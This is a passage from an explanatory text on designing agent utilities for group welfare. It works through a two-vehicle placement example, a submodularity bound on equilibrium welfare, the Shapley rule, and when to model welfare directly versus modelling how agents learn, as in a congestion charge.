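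The designer has to give each agent a utility that leads it towards higher group welfare. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) describes one standard choice, the agent's *marginal contribution*, which is the group's welfare minus what welfare would be without that agent. An agent's actions can't change what welfare would be without it, so any move that raises its own utility raises the group's welfare by the same amount.

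The agents can still get stuck. Suppose a vehicle is worth 10 at the station, 9 at the hospital and 1 in the village, and a second vehicle at the same place adds nothing. The north vehicle can go to the station or the hospital, and the south vehicle to the station or the village.

| North vehicle | South vehicle | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Station | Village | 11 |
| Hospital | Station | 19 |
| Station | Station | 10 |
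| Hospital | Village | 10 |

If the north vehicle starts at the station and the south vehicle starts in the village, neither gains by moving alone. The north vehicle would contribute 9 instead of 10, and the south vehicle 0 instead of 1. Welfare stays at 11, although 19 is possible.

The loss has a limit if welfare never falls when a vehicle is added and is *submodular*, which means that a vehicle adds less when more vehicles are already there. Let a be the placement where the vehicles settle and o the best placement. Imagine adding copies of all the vehicles at their positions in o to those in a. Together they achieve at least W(o), so the copies add at least W(o) − W(a). By submodularity, they add no more than the total that the vehicles would contribute by moving to those positions one at a time while the others stay put. No vehicle gains by moving, so this total is at most the sum of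 their present contributions, which submodularity limits to W(a). Therefore

W(o) − W(a) ≤ W(a), and so W(a) ≥ ½ W(o)

The same argument works for vehicles that never settle. If each of n vehicles has an average regret of at most ε, average welfare is at least half the best possible minus nε/2. Bergerault and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for their algorithm, which also has to learn the welfare function. How close the guaranteed welfare comes to the best possible depends on the function's *curvature*, which measures how much an agent's contribution shrinks when others are present. If the vehicles never overlap, curvature is zero and the classical argument gives no loss.

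Other designs can do better or worse in particular cases. The Shapley rule splits the value of each place equally between the vehicles there, and *Distributed control and game design* notes that this is the only such rule under which the agents' utilities always add up to total welfare. In the example, the south vehicle would then move to the station for a share of 5, the north vehicle would leave for the hospital, and welfare would reach 19. But if the hospital were worth only 4, the north vehicle would stay and share the station, and welfare would be 10 when 14 is possible. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) optimises the rule for splitting the value, and computes the fraction of the best possible welfare that every equilibrium under a given rule is guaranteed to reach.

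Designing utilities in this way avoids having to infer what the agents want and the risk of getting their learning rule wrong. But it works only because a vehicle has no wishes of its own. A city can't choose what drivers want, though it can charge them for the harm their choices do to others. It then has to know how they trade money against time. The method also learns whatever idea of welfare the comparisons express, so if they come from a transport manager who cares mostly about the station, the vehicles will learn to prioritise the station.

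### When each approach is the better choice

Modelling welfare directly is better when the decision maker can pick the outcome or programme the agents, and can also ask people to compare outcomes like the ones being considered. It is also better when people affect each other in ways that their own actions don't reveal, as with Bob's drums. It needs only a few answers from each person, but those people should have enough experience of the outcomes to judge them.

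Modelling how the agents learn makes more sense when the decision maker controls only the rules and the new rules would lead to behaviour outside the range of past data. This approach requires long records for each agent, goals that stay fixed over that time, and some evidence about how the agents learn. Bidding software meets these conditions better than most people do. Estimates for each agent also let the analyst change the aggregation rule later without collecting new data.

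For a congestion charge, a city would probably want both. It could ask residents to compare different levels of traffic, noise and cost, and use a model of drivers only to predict which levels the charge would produce. If it isn't sure how drivers learn, it can run the prediction with several learning rules and see whether the best policy changes. In the bus example it does, because the best policy depends on whether 1% or 2% of drivers switch each week. A short trial to measure that rate would help the town more than better estimates of anyone's utility.
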